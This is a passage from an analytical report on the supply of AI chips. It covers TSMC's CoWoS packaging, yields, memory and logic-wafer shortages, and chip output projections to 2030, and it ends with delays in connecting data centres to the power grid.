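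| Interposer size | Production | Wafer area ÷ interposer area | Interposers that fit | Total area that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | CoWoS-S maximum | 25.0 | 16 | 53 reticles |
| 5.5 reticles | 2026 | 15.0 | 9 | 50 reticles |
| 9.5 reticles | 2027 | 8.7 | 5 | 48 reticles |
| 14 reticles | 2028 or 2029 | 5.9 | 2 | 28 reticles |

Using oblong interposers in staggered rows can fit one or two more on each wafer. This matters most for interposers the size of 14 reticles, where it could double the number per wafer from two to four.

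TSMC's first CoWoS-L interposers measured 3.5 reticles, and 12 to 16 of that size fit on a wafer, depending on their shape. Published figures for packages per wafer vary a lot. The website Live in the Future gives 4 to 5 for CoWoS-S and 2 to 3 for CoWoS-L chips such as Nvidia's GB200, which is far too low. Anyone using those figures would underestimate chip output by a factor of four or more.

A Morgan Stanley forecast is more plausible. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports the bank's estimate that Nvidia would need 595,000 wafers in 2026 and ship 5.4 million chips, or about 9 per wafer, with 2.4 million of the chips coming from the new Rubin generation. If Rubin uses 5.5-reticle interposers and the rest use 3.5-reticle ones, the chips would need 450,000 to 520,000 wafers based on geometry alone. The remaining wafers would cover rejects and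 Nvidia's other products, such as its Vera processor.

Bigger packages can quickly use up new capacity. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) says that TSMC plans to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% by 2027. If the typical interposer grew from 5.5 to 9.5 reticles over the same period, 60% more wafers would produce 11% fewer packages. But each package would have room for 73% more silicon, so the total area would still rise by 54%. Counting chips can therefore miss most of the growth in computing, and multiplying future wafers by today's packages per wafer will overestimate the number of chips.

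The roadmap's sizes are also upper limits, and customers may choose smaller packages. TrendForce cites a report that, under current manufacturing plans, Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, will have two dies rather than the rumoured four.

### One bad joint, one lost package

A package works only if every part in it works. If each attachment succeeds with probability p and failures are independent, a package with n attachments has a yield of pⁿ. With two processor dies and twelve memory stacks, n is 14, so a 99% success rate per attachment would give a package yield of only 87%.

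TSMC claims to do much better, with a yield of over 98% for 5.5-reticle packages (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). With 14 attachments per package, this means that about one attachment in 700 fails. The planned 14-reticle package will hold 20 compute units and 20 memory stacks, so at the same failure rate its yield would be about 94%. To keep the yield at 98%, TSMC would have to reduce failures to one attachment in 2,000. This calculation is optimistic because it leaves out the bridges and any defects in the interposer.

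With packaging yield at 98%, eliminating every failure would add only 2% to output, so yield does not limit the supply of mature products in 2026. Yield matters more when a new design starts production, because a failed package can ruin the good dies and memory inside it. Nvidia discovered a problem with its Blackwell chips only after packaging, according to Morgan Stanley's account in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 2U Air-Cooled MGX GB200 NVL2 Still Suffers From “Thermal Issues”*. Scrapping the faulty units wasted CoWoS capacity and memory that were already scarce.

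### Warping

Solder joints form in a hot oven, and the package then cools by roughly 200 °C. Silicon shrinks by about 3 parts per million for each degree, and a typical organic substrate by about 15. From the centre to the edge of a square interposer, the mismatch comes to about 0.06 mm at 3.3 reticles and 0.13 mm at 14 reticles. The solder keeps the layers from sliding past each other, so the package bends like the metal strip in a thermostat. Bending can crack dies and pull joints out of line.

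*Floorplet* (2023), a method for arranging dies in a package, includes a formula for how much the package warps. Away from the edges, the difference in height grows with the square of the distance from the centre. A package twice as wide therefore warps about four times as much, if its materials and thickness stay the same.

Engineers can reduce the problem. In CoWoS-L, the resin around the bridges absorbs some of the stress, and the test packages that Hu and colleagues built survived 1,500 cycles between −40 °C and 125 °C. Pieces of blank silicon also add stiffness. Some H100s have one in place of the sixth memory stack, and *DarwinWafer* (2025) describes a wafer-sized interposer that holds 64 dies and has blank pieces around its edge.

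Above 3 reticles, the package also interacts much more with the circuit board and the cooling system, Jun He said in a speech reported in 聯合新聞網's *台積電先進封裝加速進擊 多家AI客戶良率穩定超過98%*. Shortages make this worse because customers who cannot get enough boards from one supplier buy from several, and each supplier's boards respond differently to heat and force. TSMC's process then works in a narrower range of conditions, and the company has to repeat its tests for each supplier's boards.

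### Materials and machines

Customers need substrates to make use of a new packaging line, and substrates require T-glass, a scarce glass cloth that expands very little when hot and so helps keep the substrate flat. According to TrendForce, the CoWoS shortage has spread to substrates, packaging materials and production equipment. Nvidia reserved large amounts of T-glass and substrates early, while delays in securing critical components have held back some of its rivals, including Google.

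Packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). A machine ordered in October 2026 would therefore arrive in May 2027 at the earliest, and TSMC would still have to install and test it. Equipment makers told DIGITIMES, which published the article, that they were waiting for TSMC to divide up its orders, and this wait could delay deliveries further.

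These obstacles make CoWoS output hard to raise within a given year, but much easier to raise over two or three. Jun He said that capacity had nearly doubled in each of the past three years, and that supply was getting close to demand. A nine-month wait is short for the chip industry, and TSMC can adapt some equipment from older smartphone-chip packaging lines.

### Rectangular panels

TSMC's planned successor, Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate (CoPoS), replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. A panel 310 mm on each side has 36% more area than a wafer and wastes less of it at the edges. In a plain grid, the panel holds 16 square interposers of 5.5 reticles, compared with 9 on a wafer. For interposers of 9.5 reticles, it holds 9, compared with 5. The panel therefore has room for about 80% more packages, roughly twice the percentage gain in area.

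CoPoS is not ready for production in late 2026. VisEra, a TSMC subsidiary, had the first demonstration machines in place by June, according to Chen's *Global suppliers race accelerates* (2026). In July, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the company was still building its trial line and would need about a year for the technology and its yield to mature. The remaining problems are warped panels, unstable materials and immature equipment, according to 聯合新聞網's report of his remarks, *台積電CoPoS進度曝光 魏哲家：試驗線建置中、良率約再一年成熟*. TrendForce expects pilot production in mid-2027 and full production in 2028 or 2029, according to its *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026).

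Glass makes the warping harder to control. *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025) reports that glass interposers warp ten times as much as silicon ones. This figure may overstate the problem for CoPoS, which uses glass mainly as a carrier during production. Still, TSMC doesn't expect panels to replace CoWoS soon for the largest processors (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon*), even though large packages gain the most from a panel's rectangular shape.

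### Intel's bridges and outside assemblers

In Intel's Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB), small silicon bridges sit in the substrate beneath the edges of neighbouring dies, as *Chiplet-Gym* (2024) explains. EMIB needs no interposer, which saves a good deal of silicon and processing. MForum.ru's *TSMC* (2026), a Russian trade report, puts its cost at up to a few hundred dollars per chip, compared with $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS. It also reports that Intel could already make packages 6 reticles in size and was aiming for 8 in 2026.

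The drawback is that all the other connections must run through the substrate's coarser wiring. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical vias through the bridges to shorten the signal paths. Google may adopt it in 2027, and Amazon is testing EMIB, but TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the main method until 2028. One reason is yield, which press reports put at about 90% for EMIB-T. At that yield, Intel could lose 120 memory stacks for every 100 packages with twelve stacks each, whereas TSMC at 98% would lose 24. EMIB also doesn't relieve the shortage of substrates, and may worsen it, because it makes them harder to manufacture.

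Outside assembly firms such as Amkor and SPIL already take some of the work that TSMC cannot handle. They don't make silicon interposers or bridges and have to buy them from a chip manufacturer, so their extra lines depend on that manufacturer's output. Some are also moving to panels. 聯合新聞網's *國際半導體展 聚焦CoPoS和面板級封裝量產進展* reports that Powertech plans production in mid-2027 on panels of up to 510 by 515 mm, nearly four times the area of a wafer, and that ASE will start bringing a large-panel line into use in early 2027.

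### Chips the size of a wafer

Cerebras, an American chip company, avoids the packaging step by leaving the wafer almost whole. Its processor is a single chip with the memory and wiring already on it, so there are no separate dies to join. A chip this large always has defects, so Cerebras fills it with many identical small cores and keeps about 1% of them as spares, according to *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), a survey of such designs. But memory on the processor wafer takes up much more space per bit than HBM, so a large model has to be spread over several wafers.

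TSMC's System-on-Wafer is also the size of a wafer, but TSMC assembles it from tested dies. The version with HBM, SoW-X, will combine up to 16 compute dies with 64 memory stacks on an area of more than 40 reticles, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電先進封裝也有好消息*. TSMC expects to have it ready in 2029, and has made a simpler version without HBM since 2024. SoW-X will shorten the connections between dies that would otherwise sit in separate packages, but it won't save much packaging capacity, since each unit takes up an entire wafer.

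## How much could packaging, memory and wafer supply limit the number of AI chips?

TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging grew almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025, and according to published estimates it will nearly quadruple between then and the end of 2028. Packaging is still scarce in late 2026, but memory and the most advanced processor wafers have become scarce too, and suppliers need longer to expand production of those.

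### CoWoS capacity from 2023 to 2028

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity in wafers, so the figures come from analysts and the press. Epoch AI took the 2023 to 2025 estimates from TrendForce and from SemiWiki, a chip industry website. For 2026, TrendForce cites Taiwan's Economic Daily News, which quoted an estimate from institutional investors. For 2027, Chen reported market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month, while Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives a target of 227,000. The 2028 figure comes from the Taiwanese site TechNews, as cited in AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

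| Year | Capacity at year-end (wafers per month) | Wafers over the whole year | Growth in yearly wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 0.31 million | |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 0.65 million | 2.1× |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 1.2 million | 1.9× |
| 2027 | 200,000–227,000 | 2.1 million | 1.7× |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 2.8 million | 1.4× |

The yearly totals use the middle of each range and assume that capacity rises evenly through the year, with every line running full.

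TSMC itself forecast in May 2026 that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which is at least 19-fold. Dividing the 2027 estimates by 19 gives at most 11,000 to 12,000 wafers a month in 2022. This fits well with the 13,000 to 16,000 a month in 2023, so the press figures are probably roughly right.

The figures don't all agree. Tom's Hardware also gives "over 106,000" for 2026, which looks more like an average for the year than a year-end figure. If the 227,000 for 2027 is also an average, TSMC is expanding considerably faster than the 2028 estimate implies.

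TrendForce's report estimates that outside assembly firms will add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month to TSMC's capacity in 2026, which would bring the industry total close to 200,000. Some of this may be double counting, since these firms often do only part of the work. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* relays Taiwanese analysts' estimates that Intel's EMIB-T capacity will be equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. The 2028 figure would be about a sixth of TSMC's capacity.

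Nvidia takes the largest share. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that Nvidia would need 595,000 wafers in 2026, or 60% of the supply, which implies a total of just under a million. The table's total is 1.2 million, probably because TSMC has since raised its plans.

### Why packaging and memory were the bottleneck in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value. But they used only about 12% of advanced logic wafers, which carry the processor dies. Epoch AI counted wafers made with 3 to 5 nm processes. These numbers are names for generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

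The calculation starts with the number of chips each company shipped, which Epoch AI infers mainly from revenue and estimated prices. It adds the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock, then multiplies each type of chip by what it needs in silicon, memory and packaging, with an allowance for rejects. Finally, it divides these needs by the total supply:

- For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price and scales up for TSMC's market share of about 90%. The result is 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.
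- For memory, it uses the market size that Micron has given, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.
- For packaging, it uses the year-end capacities in the table, which give 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.

The packaging total is a little below the table's 0.65 million because Epoch AI allows for time lags. A chip that Nvidia ships in December went through packaging in October, and its logic wafer came out of the fab around August. Epoch AI therefore compares 2025's chips with packaging and memory supply from eight weeks earlier and logic supply from 16 weeks earlier.

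Most of the inputs are uncertain, including prices, yields and the lags, so Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws each input at random from a plausible range, computes the shares, and repeats this many times. The published shares are the medians of these results. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, which breaks the estimates down by quarter, uses 10,000 draws.

Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks. The four designers used 12% of logic wafers and could have outbid phone and laptop makers for some of the rest, but making many more AI chips would have required more packaging and memory than existed.

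However, a high share does not prove a shortage of HBM, because AI chips are almost the only products that use it and would take most of it even in a glut. Epoch AI's packaging figure is stronger evidence because it is a share of capacity. If the four designers used over 90% of capacity, less than 10% can have been idle. The memory figure is a share of sales, so it doesn't show how much capacity was idle. Prices and sold-out order books are therefore better evidence of a memory shortage than the 90% figure.

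The simulation draws each input independently, so its uncertainty range will be too narrow if several estimates are wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI checks its annual figures against estimates it calls independent, but these include estimates from SemiWiki and TrendForce, which are also the sources of its packaging capacity figures. The simulation also leaves out parts that Google and Amazon had in stock, and chip designers such as Microsoft, Meta and Huawei. None of these problems could plausibly close the gap between 12% and 90%.

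Even so, designers could not simply use the rest of the logic wafers. According to TrendForce, they settle most designs one to three years ahead, and a design works only on the manufacturing process it was made for. Epoch AI itself lists logic wafers among the three main bottlenecks and says all three have been tight since 2023.

### Shortages in late 2026

In June, TrendForce relayed an estimate that CoWoS supply was about 20% short of demand and would be about 10% short by the end of the year. If packaging were the only limit, closing a 20% gap would raise output by a quarter. The computing capacity of new AI chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so it grows by a quarter in only three months. Closing a 10% gap would add about as much as six weeks of growth. The true gap may be smaller, because customers who expect to receive less than they order have reason to order more than they need.

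TSMC's remarks about capacity became a little more relaxed during the year. In July its chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In October its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that demand remained strong and that TSMC would ensure sufficient capacity (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*). Wei also hinted that TSMC would help customers who had chosen Intel's packaging and could not get enough of it, so he probably expects to have some spare capacity (Asianet Newsable, *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*). However, TSMC is reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by 20%, which suggests that the shortage is not about to end.

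Testing could also slow the output of finished packages. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as a chip from the previous generation, Hopper, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. But a Blackwell chip has roughly 2.4 times the computing capacity of an H100, a Hopper chip, so testing time per unit of computing capacity has risen by only 25% to 70%.

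#### Logic wafers

Logic wafers have become much scarcer since 2025. If the number of wafers needed for AI chips doubles twice, it will rise from 12% of the 2025 supply to almost half. AI chips also need the same manufacturing process as many other products. TrendForce explains that they are moving from 4 nm to 3 nm between late 2025 and 2026, before most high-end phone and PC processors have moved from 3 nm to 2 nm. Samsung and Intel lag in making 3 nm chips for other companies, so nearly all of this demand falls on TSMC. The processors that work alongside AI chips add to the demand, and Wei said in July that AI agents were increasing the need for these processors.

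3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity were all still short in September (Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026)). TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm and building more 3 nm fabs. As of October, it planned to start production at one fab in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and a second in Taiwan and one in Japan in 2028 (华尔街见闻's *台積电法说会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the earnings call). Phone makers should also free some 3 nm capacity as they move to 2 nm. TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028 (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC sees 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (2026)). The logic shortage may therefore be worst in 2026 and 2027.

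#### Memory

The memory shortage looks likely to last longest. SK Hynix, which supplies HBM to Nvidia, expects demand to exceed supply until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The shortage affects both DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and HBM, which is made from DRAM. Memory makers can shift more DRAM production to HBM, but that leaves less for phones, PCs and games consoles, whose makers have already had trouble avoiding price rises.

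聯合新聞網's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約* reports that SK Hynix has sold all its DRAM and HBM capacity up to 2029, and that its long-term contracts, usually for five years, cover a little over 50% of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The rest is presumably under shorter or looser agreements, which customers could more easily abandon. The company's forecast of a shortage until 2030 deserves some scepticism, because SK Hynix benefits when customers expect scarcity and sign long contracts at high prices. But the contracts are real commitments, and they cover years in which packaging should be easier to get.

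### How long it takes to build more

Packaging capacity is the quickest of the three to add, even though its machines take seven to nine months or more to arrive. The wires on a CoWoS interposer are tens of times wider than the finest features of a processor, so most of the work doesn't need the newest machines. Packaging capacity also costs less. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Huang put the year's capital budget at $60 to $64 billion, with 70% to 80% for advanced processes and 10% to 20% for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. TSMC is therefore spending less than $13 billion to nearly double its CoWoS capacity in 2026.

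Some parts of the packaging chain are slower to expand. GlobalFoundries agreed in October 2026 to make silicon interposers for TSMC in the United States, but production will not ramp up until the first half of 2028.

A logic fab typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It needs very clean rooms and some of the most complex machines in the world. TSMC can sometimes build much faster when it repeats a process it already runs. In October 2026 it announced the second of its new 3 nm fabs in Taiwan, with production planned for the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later, though it may have started preparing before the announcement. A new process takes five to seven years from development to high-volume production, Wei said in July.

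In cost and construction time, memory plants are closer to logic fabs than to packaging lines. SK Hynix is building a $13 billion plant that is due to start operating only in 2030 (Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*). The company raised its spending on capacity by about a third in 2026, to at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion), and plans another large increase in 2027. Much of the memory from that spending will reach customers near the end of the decade.

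Packaging capacity can catch up with a surge in demand within a year or two, while memory and logic capacity may need three or more. Packaging was the first bottleneck of the AI boom because so little capacity existed in 2023, but it was easier to expand than memory or logic.

### How many chips the plans allow by 2030

The packaging figures give a rough upper limit on the supply of AI chips. In 2025 companies sold about 13 million H100e of new chips, and CoWoS lines could process 0.65 million wafers, which gives about 20 H100e per wafer. This ratio should rise as designers move to newer processes. If new computing capacity grew 2.5-fold in 2025 while the number of wafers per year grew 2.1-fold, computing capacity per wafer rose by about 20%.

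The slow case in the table below keeps that 20% a year and assumes that packaging also grows by 20% a year after 2028. The fast case assumes that computing per wafer grows by 50% a year and the number of wafers by 40% a year, roughly TSMC's rate of expansion from 2026 to 2028.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers in 2030 | 4.1 million | 5.6 million |
| New H100e in 2026 | 29 million | 36 million |
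| New H100e in 2030 | 200 million | 850 million |
| Total H100e sold by end of 2030 | 550 million | 1.6 billion |

The figures for 2026 are close to the 30 million that the recent trend implies, so the method is at least not far off at the start. If the total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 2 billion H100e by the end of 2030, which is above the fast case. Keeping to that trend until 2028 would require about 50% more computing per wafer every year. Packaging plans are therefore too small to sustain recent growth unless designers get much more computing from each wafer than they did in 2025, or TSMC raises its plans again, as it has done repeatedly. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, said that by July the company's expected equipment needs had reached 1.9 times the original estimate.

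If each wafer yields five to nine packages, 4.1 to 5.6 million wafers would make about 20 to 50 million packages. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a much wider range of 7.4 to 144 million AI chips for 2030, based on growth of 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year. The lower end is already out of date. Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to ship 5.4 million chips in 2026, and according to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 1.3 million of Google's chips in the second and third quarters alone.

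Memory could hold the total well below what packaging allows. If 30 million H100e were added in 2026, HBM output then grew by 50% a year, and each H100e kept needing the same amount of memory, the total would reach only about 400 million by the end of 2030. The 50% growth rate is only illustrative, but the example shows why memory makers' building plans matter at least as much as TSMC's packaging plans.

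The supply of logic wafers would also have to grow. AI chips used about 400,000 logic wafers in 2025, or two for every three CoWoS wafers, based on Epoch AI's estimate of packaging supply. At that ratio, the 2030 cases would require 2.7 to 3.7 million logic wafers, about as many as the world made on advanced processes in 2025.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more optimistic. It finds that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates until 2030, if investment continues. However, the number of digital workers worldwide depends on the total supply of chips. A company can keep enlarging its models by taking a bigger share of that supply, even if the total grows slowly.

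### Skilled labour and lithography in the 2030s

Money and time can relax all of these limits, so forecasts for the 2030s have to consider constraints that are harder to overcome with money. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, 2025) identifies skilled people as the bottleneck. It considers a significant expansion plausible but concludes that manufacturing alone is unlikely to provide more than 10^36 cumulative operations by 2034.

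That limit of 10^36 operations is far more than the chips in any supply forecast could perform. An H100e running without pause at its rated 8-bit speed does about 6.2 × 10^22 operations a year, so reaching the limit in one year would take 16 trillion H100e. The 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025 would need about 800,000 years. To reach it by the end of 2034, the world's total capacity would have to grow 4.8-fold every year, to about 25 trillion H100e, and more in practice because chips don't run at full speed all the time. If capacity instead grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 76 billion H100e, and the chips could have done about 5 × 10^33 operations by then, one two-hundredth of the limit.

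Negele and colleagues use the 10^36 figure to rule out scenarios in which transformative AI needs an astronomical amount of computing. It may help with that, but it cannot provide an upper limit on the number of digital workers in 2035. A shortage of engineers and technicians could still slow the industry well before 2035, especially if TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel all try to staff new plants at once.

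Lithography machines may set a tighter limit. The finest layers of an advanced processor require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use it. *Chip Manufacturing Constraints as a Structural Barrier to Orbital Compute*, an online analysis that relies on analysts' forecasts, reports that 48 EUV machines shipped in 2025 and expects 64 to 67 in 2026, 80 to 85 in 2027, and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. If these forecasts are right, yearly shipments will only about double in five years.

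The supply of wafers can grow faster or slower than that, because machines stay in use for many years and fabs keep getting more wafers from each one. But advanced wafer output seems unlikely to grow anywhere near 2.5-fold a year. The number of AI chips has grown so quickly partly because they started from 12% of the supply. Their share can increase about eightfold at most, which would leave no advanced chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. After that, the number of AI chips could grow only as fast as the industry, and further growth in computing would have to come from better chips.

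A newer version of the technology, High-NA EUV, prints finer detail. TSMC plans to adopt it in 2030, when Wei expects it to be mature and cheap enough for mass production, so it will add little to chip supply before then.

### Dependence on Taiwan

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic wafers, most of them in Taiwan. According to TecnoAndroid, all of TSMC's packaging capacity is in Taiwan, so the company has to fly wafers there from its Arizona fab to turn them into finished chips.

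A war, blockade or major earthquake could therefore stop most of the world's supply of new AI chips. The chips already in data centres would keep running, so the number of digital workers would stop growing instead of collapsing. But if capacity would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in a year, a year without new chips would leave the world with 40% of the computing it would have had. Factories in other countries could not fill the gap quickly because they take so long to build.

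TSMC is slowly spreading its production beyond Taiwan. In July it raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion, which includes packaging plants. Over the next several years it plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, compared with five or six abroad. Taiwan will probably still have most of the capacity in 2030.

### Why suppliers hesitate to build more

A fab or memory plant takes years to build and more years to pay for itself. If demand falls just as it opens, the supplier bears most of the loss. Suppliers therefore have good reason to build somewhat too little, even though AI companies gain from having more chips than they need, or at least from cheaper ones.

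TSMC's spending fits this pattern. In October it raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth from slightly above 40% to 44% but left its capital budget unchanged. 华尔街见闻 reports that analysts expect TSMC's capital spending in 2027 to be $75 billion on average, with Goldman Sachs forecasting $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. That would be 20% to 45% more than in 2026, a big increase for a chipmaker but far less than the growth in demand for AI computing.

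SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders, two and a half times the minimum it will spend on capacity in 2026. Much of that cash comes from a one-off gain on its stake in Kioxia, another memory maker, so the comparison overstates its caution about expanding. Ganglani reports that SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, despite record profits, because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending. The Bank of Korea has warned that South Korea's exports could fall up to $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if American technology companies cut back.

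Contracts that commit customers to buying for up to five years make it less risky for suppliers to expand. Suppliers also expand because they fear losing business to rivals. TSMC used to stop adding capacity for a process once it had reached its target, but it is now adding more for 3 nm. Wei said the company had no intention of leaving business to others. TSMC is also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk plans to build, provided that TSMC runs the plant.

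Besides considering what customers say they will need, TSMC has sent its own teams to American data centres to check construction progress and whether the sites have power. Wei said the results were good. If the teams find too many sites waiting for electricity, TSMC has reason to build fewer fabs, so a power shortage in one year could reduce the supply of chips several years later.

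## Why does it take years to connect a data centre to the grid?

Builders can finish a data centre in two to three years, but a new high-voltage line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). A site that needs a new line may therefore have its chips years before it has power. At a 1-gigawatt site filled with GB200s, about 900,000 H100e would be idle during the wait. They could run about 6 million digital workers if 44% of them did inference at the earlier ratio of 15 workers per H100e.

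### Annual energy and peak capacity

A grid can produce plenty of electricity over a year and still be unable to supply one more large site. Grids store little electricity, so supply must match demand at every moment. Planners therefore plan for the hour of highest demand, which is often on a hot summer afternoon or a cold winter morning.

Suppose a grid's power plants can produce 100 GW at any hour, while demand averages 60 GW and peaks at 95 GW. Over a year, the plants could generate 350 terawatt-hours more than customers use, enough for 40 data centres that each draw a constant gigawatt. But at the peak hour, the plants have only 5 GW to spare, enough for five. Planners also hold some of that spare capacity in reserve for breakdowns, so they may not accept even one.

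PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, expects to be short of peak capacity. It holds auctions to pay power plants in advance to be available. The July 2026 auction bought 138,318 MW for the year that starts in mid-2028, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* (2026). National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) reports that this was 6,831 MW less than PJM's reliability requirement. The requirement includes a reserve, so the shortfall doesn't make blackouts certain, but it raises the risk above PJM's standard of about one shortage in ten years.

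The power also has to reach the site. The utility AES Ohio forecasts 6.3 GW of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak, according to *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states. AES Ohio's existing lines and substations could not carry that much, even if plants elsewhere had power to spare.

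### From request to full power

A developer in the PJM region first asks the local utility for a connection, stating how much power the site needs and when. The utility studies the request under its own procedures, and PJM checks the effects on the wider grid.

In a load study, engineers simulate the grid at peak demand with the new site added, then again with an important line or plant out of service. If a line overloads or the voltage drops too far, they work out which upgrades would fix it. PJM's main queue, which handles new power plants and some requests for transmission service, has three rounds of these studies. In November 2026, PJM proposed a single 12-month process for large loads and new generation. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) quotes PJM's claim that this should be twice as fast as the current process, which implies that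 studies now take about two years. PJM expects to open the first application window in late November 2027, so the faster process won't produce results until late 2028.

The study estimates the cost and completion date of the upgrades. The developer then signs contracts and provides financial security, so the utility doesn't have to pay for the upgrades if the project fails.

New transmission lines need permits, and the time this takes varies widely. Texas law gives the state's utility commission 180 days to rule on most new lines. SunZia, an 885 km line that crosses federal land in New Mexico and Arizona, took about 15 years to go from its federal application in 2008 to the start of construction in 2023.

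The utility then needs transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, the breakers and switches that cut off faulty equipment. Crews build the lines and substations, test them, and turn on power to the site, often one building at a time. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, doesn't let large sites change their demand by more than 20 MW a minute, so a gigawatt site would need at least 50 minutes to go from zero to full power.

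Some of these steps can overlap. If a developer orders transformers at the start of a two-year study and they take two and a half years to arrive, the two steps together take two and a half years. A new line would probably take longer than both, so a shorter study helps most where the existing lines are almost adequate. SPP evidently expects some large sites to wait a long time, since it offers them a temporary, interruptible service for up to seven years while they arrange permanent supply and wait for upgrades.

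Other countries have similar delays. EirGrid, Ireland's grid operator, said in 2022 that it was unlikely to connect further data centres around Dublin before 2028, so some developers faced a six-year wait before the usual steps could start.

### Turbines, transformers and electricians

Gas turbines are scarce because many utilities and data centre developers want new gas plants at the same time. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large turbines, ended 2025 with orders and reservations for about 83 GW. It planned to make about 20 GW a year from mid-2026, so the backlog equals about four years of production. A buyer without a reservation would probably get a turbine around 2030 and then need time to install it. PJM seems to expect similar waits. It wants to buy extra capacity to cover its shortfall, but would give the new plants until the year starting in mid-2032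 to begin operating.

Large transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive in the United States in mid-2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, and those that connect power plants to the grid took 144 weeks. Manufacturers build each large unit to order, using a special steel that few mills produce. A gigawatt site may need several of these units. Utilities have also reported waits of more than two years for the largest circuit breakers.

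The supply of electricians can't grow quickly, because an apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 81,000 openings for electricians a year from 2024 to 2034, many of them to replace people who retire or change jobs. Data centres can attract electricians by offering higher wages, but that leaves fewer for other projects, including the power lines and substations that data centres need.

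New power plants also have to join a queue. ENR's *Grid Operator PJM Interconnection Aims Changes to Speed New Capacity Adds* (2026) reports that PJM's reopened queue has 811 projects totalling 220 GW, far more than the 30 GW of extra demand expected by 2030. But Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only 13% of the capacity that applied to join US grids from 2000 to 2019 was operating by the end of 2024. At that rate, PJM's queue would yield about 29 GW, some of it after 2030 and some from plants that can't run at full power during the peak hour. Stricter entry rules may improve the rate, but PJM has far less spare supply on the way than the size of its queue suggests.

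### Why queues overstate demand

Developers apply in several places because they don't know which utility will connect them first. A company that wants one 500 MW data centre and applies at five sites adds 2.5 GW to the queues. Other developers apply without a customer or financing, hoping to sell the site once it has a place in the queue.

Engineers have to study these requests even if nobody builds the projects, and they may design upgrades for demand that never arrives. When a project withdraws, the study results for projects behind it in the queue can change, and engineers may have to repeat the studies.

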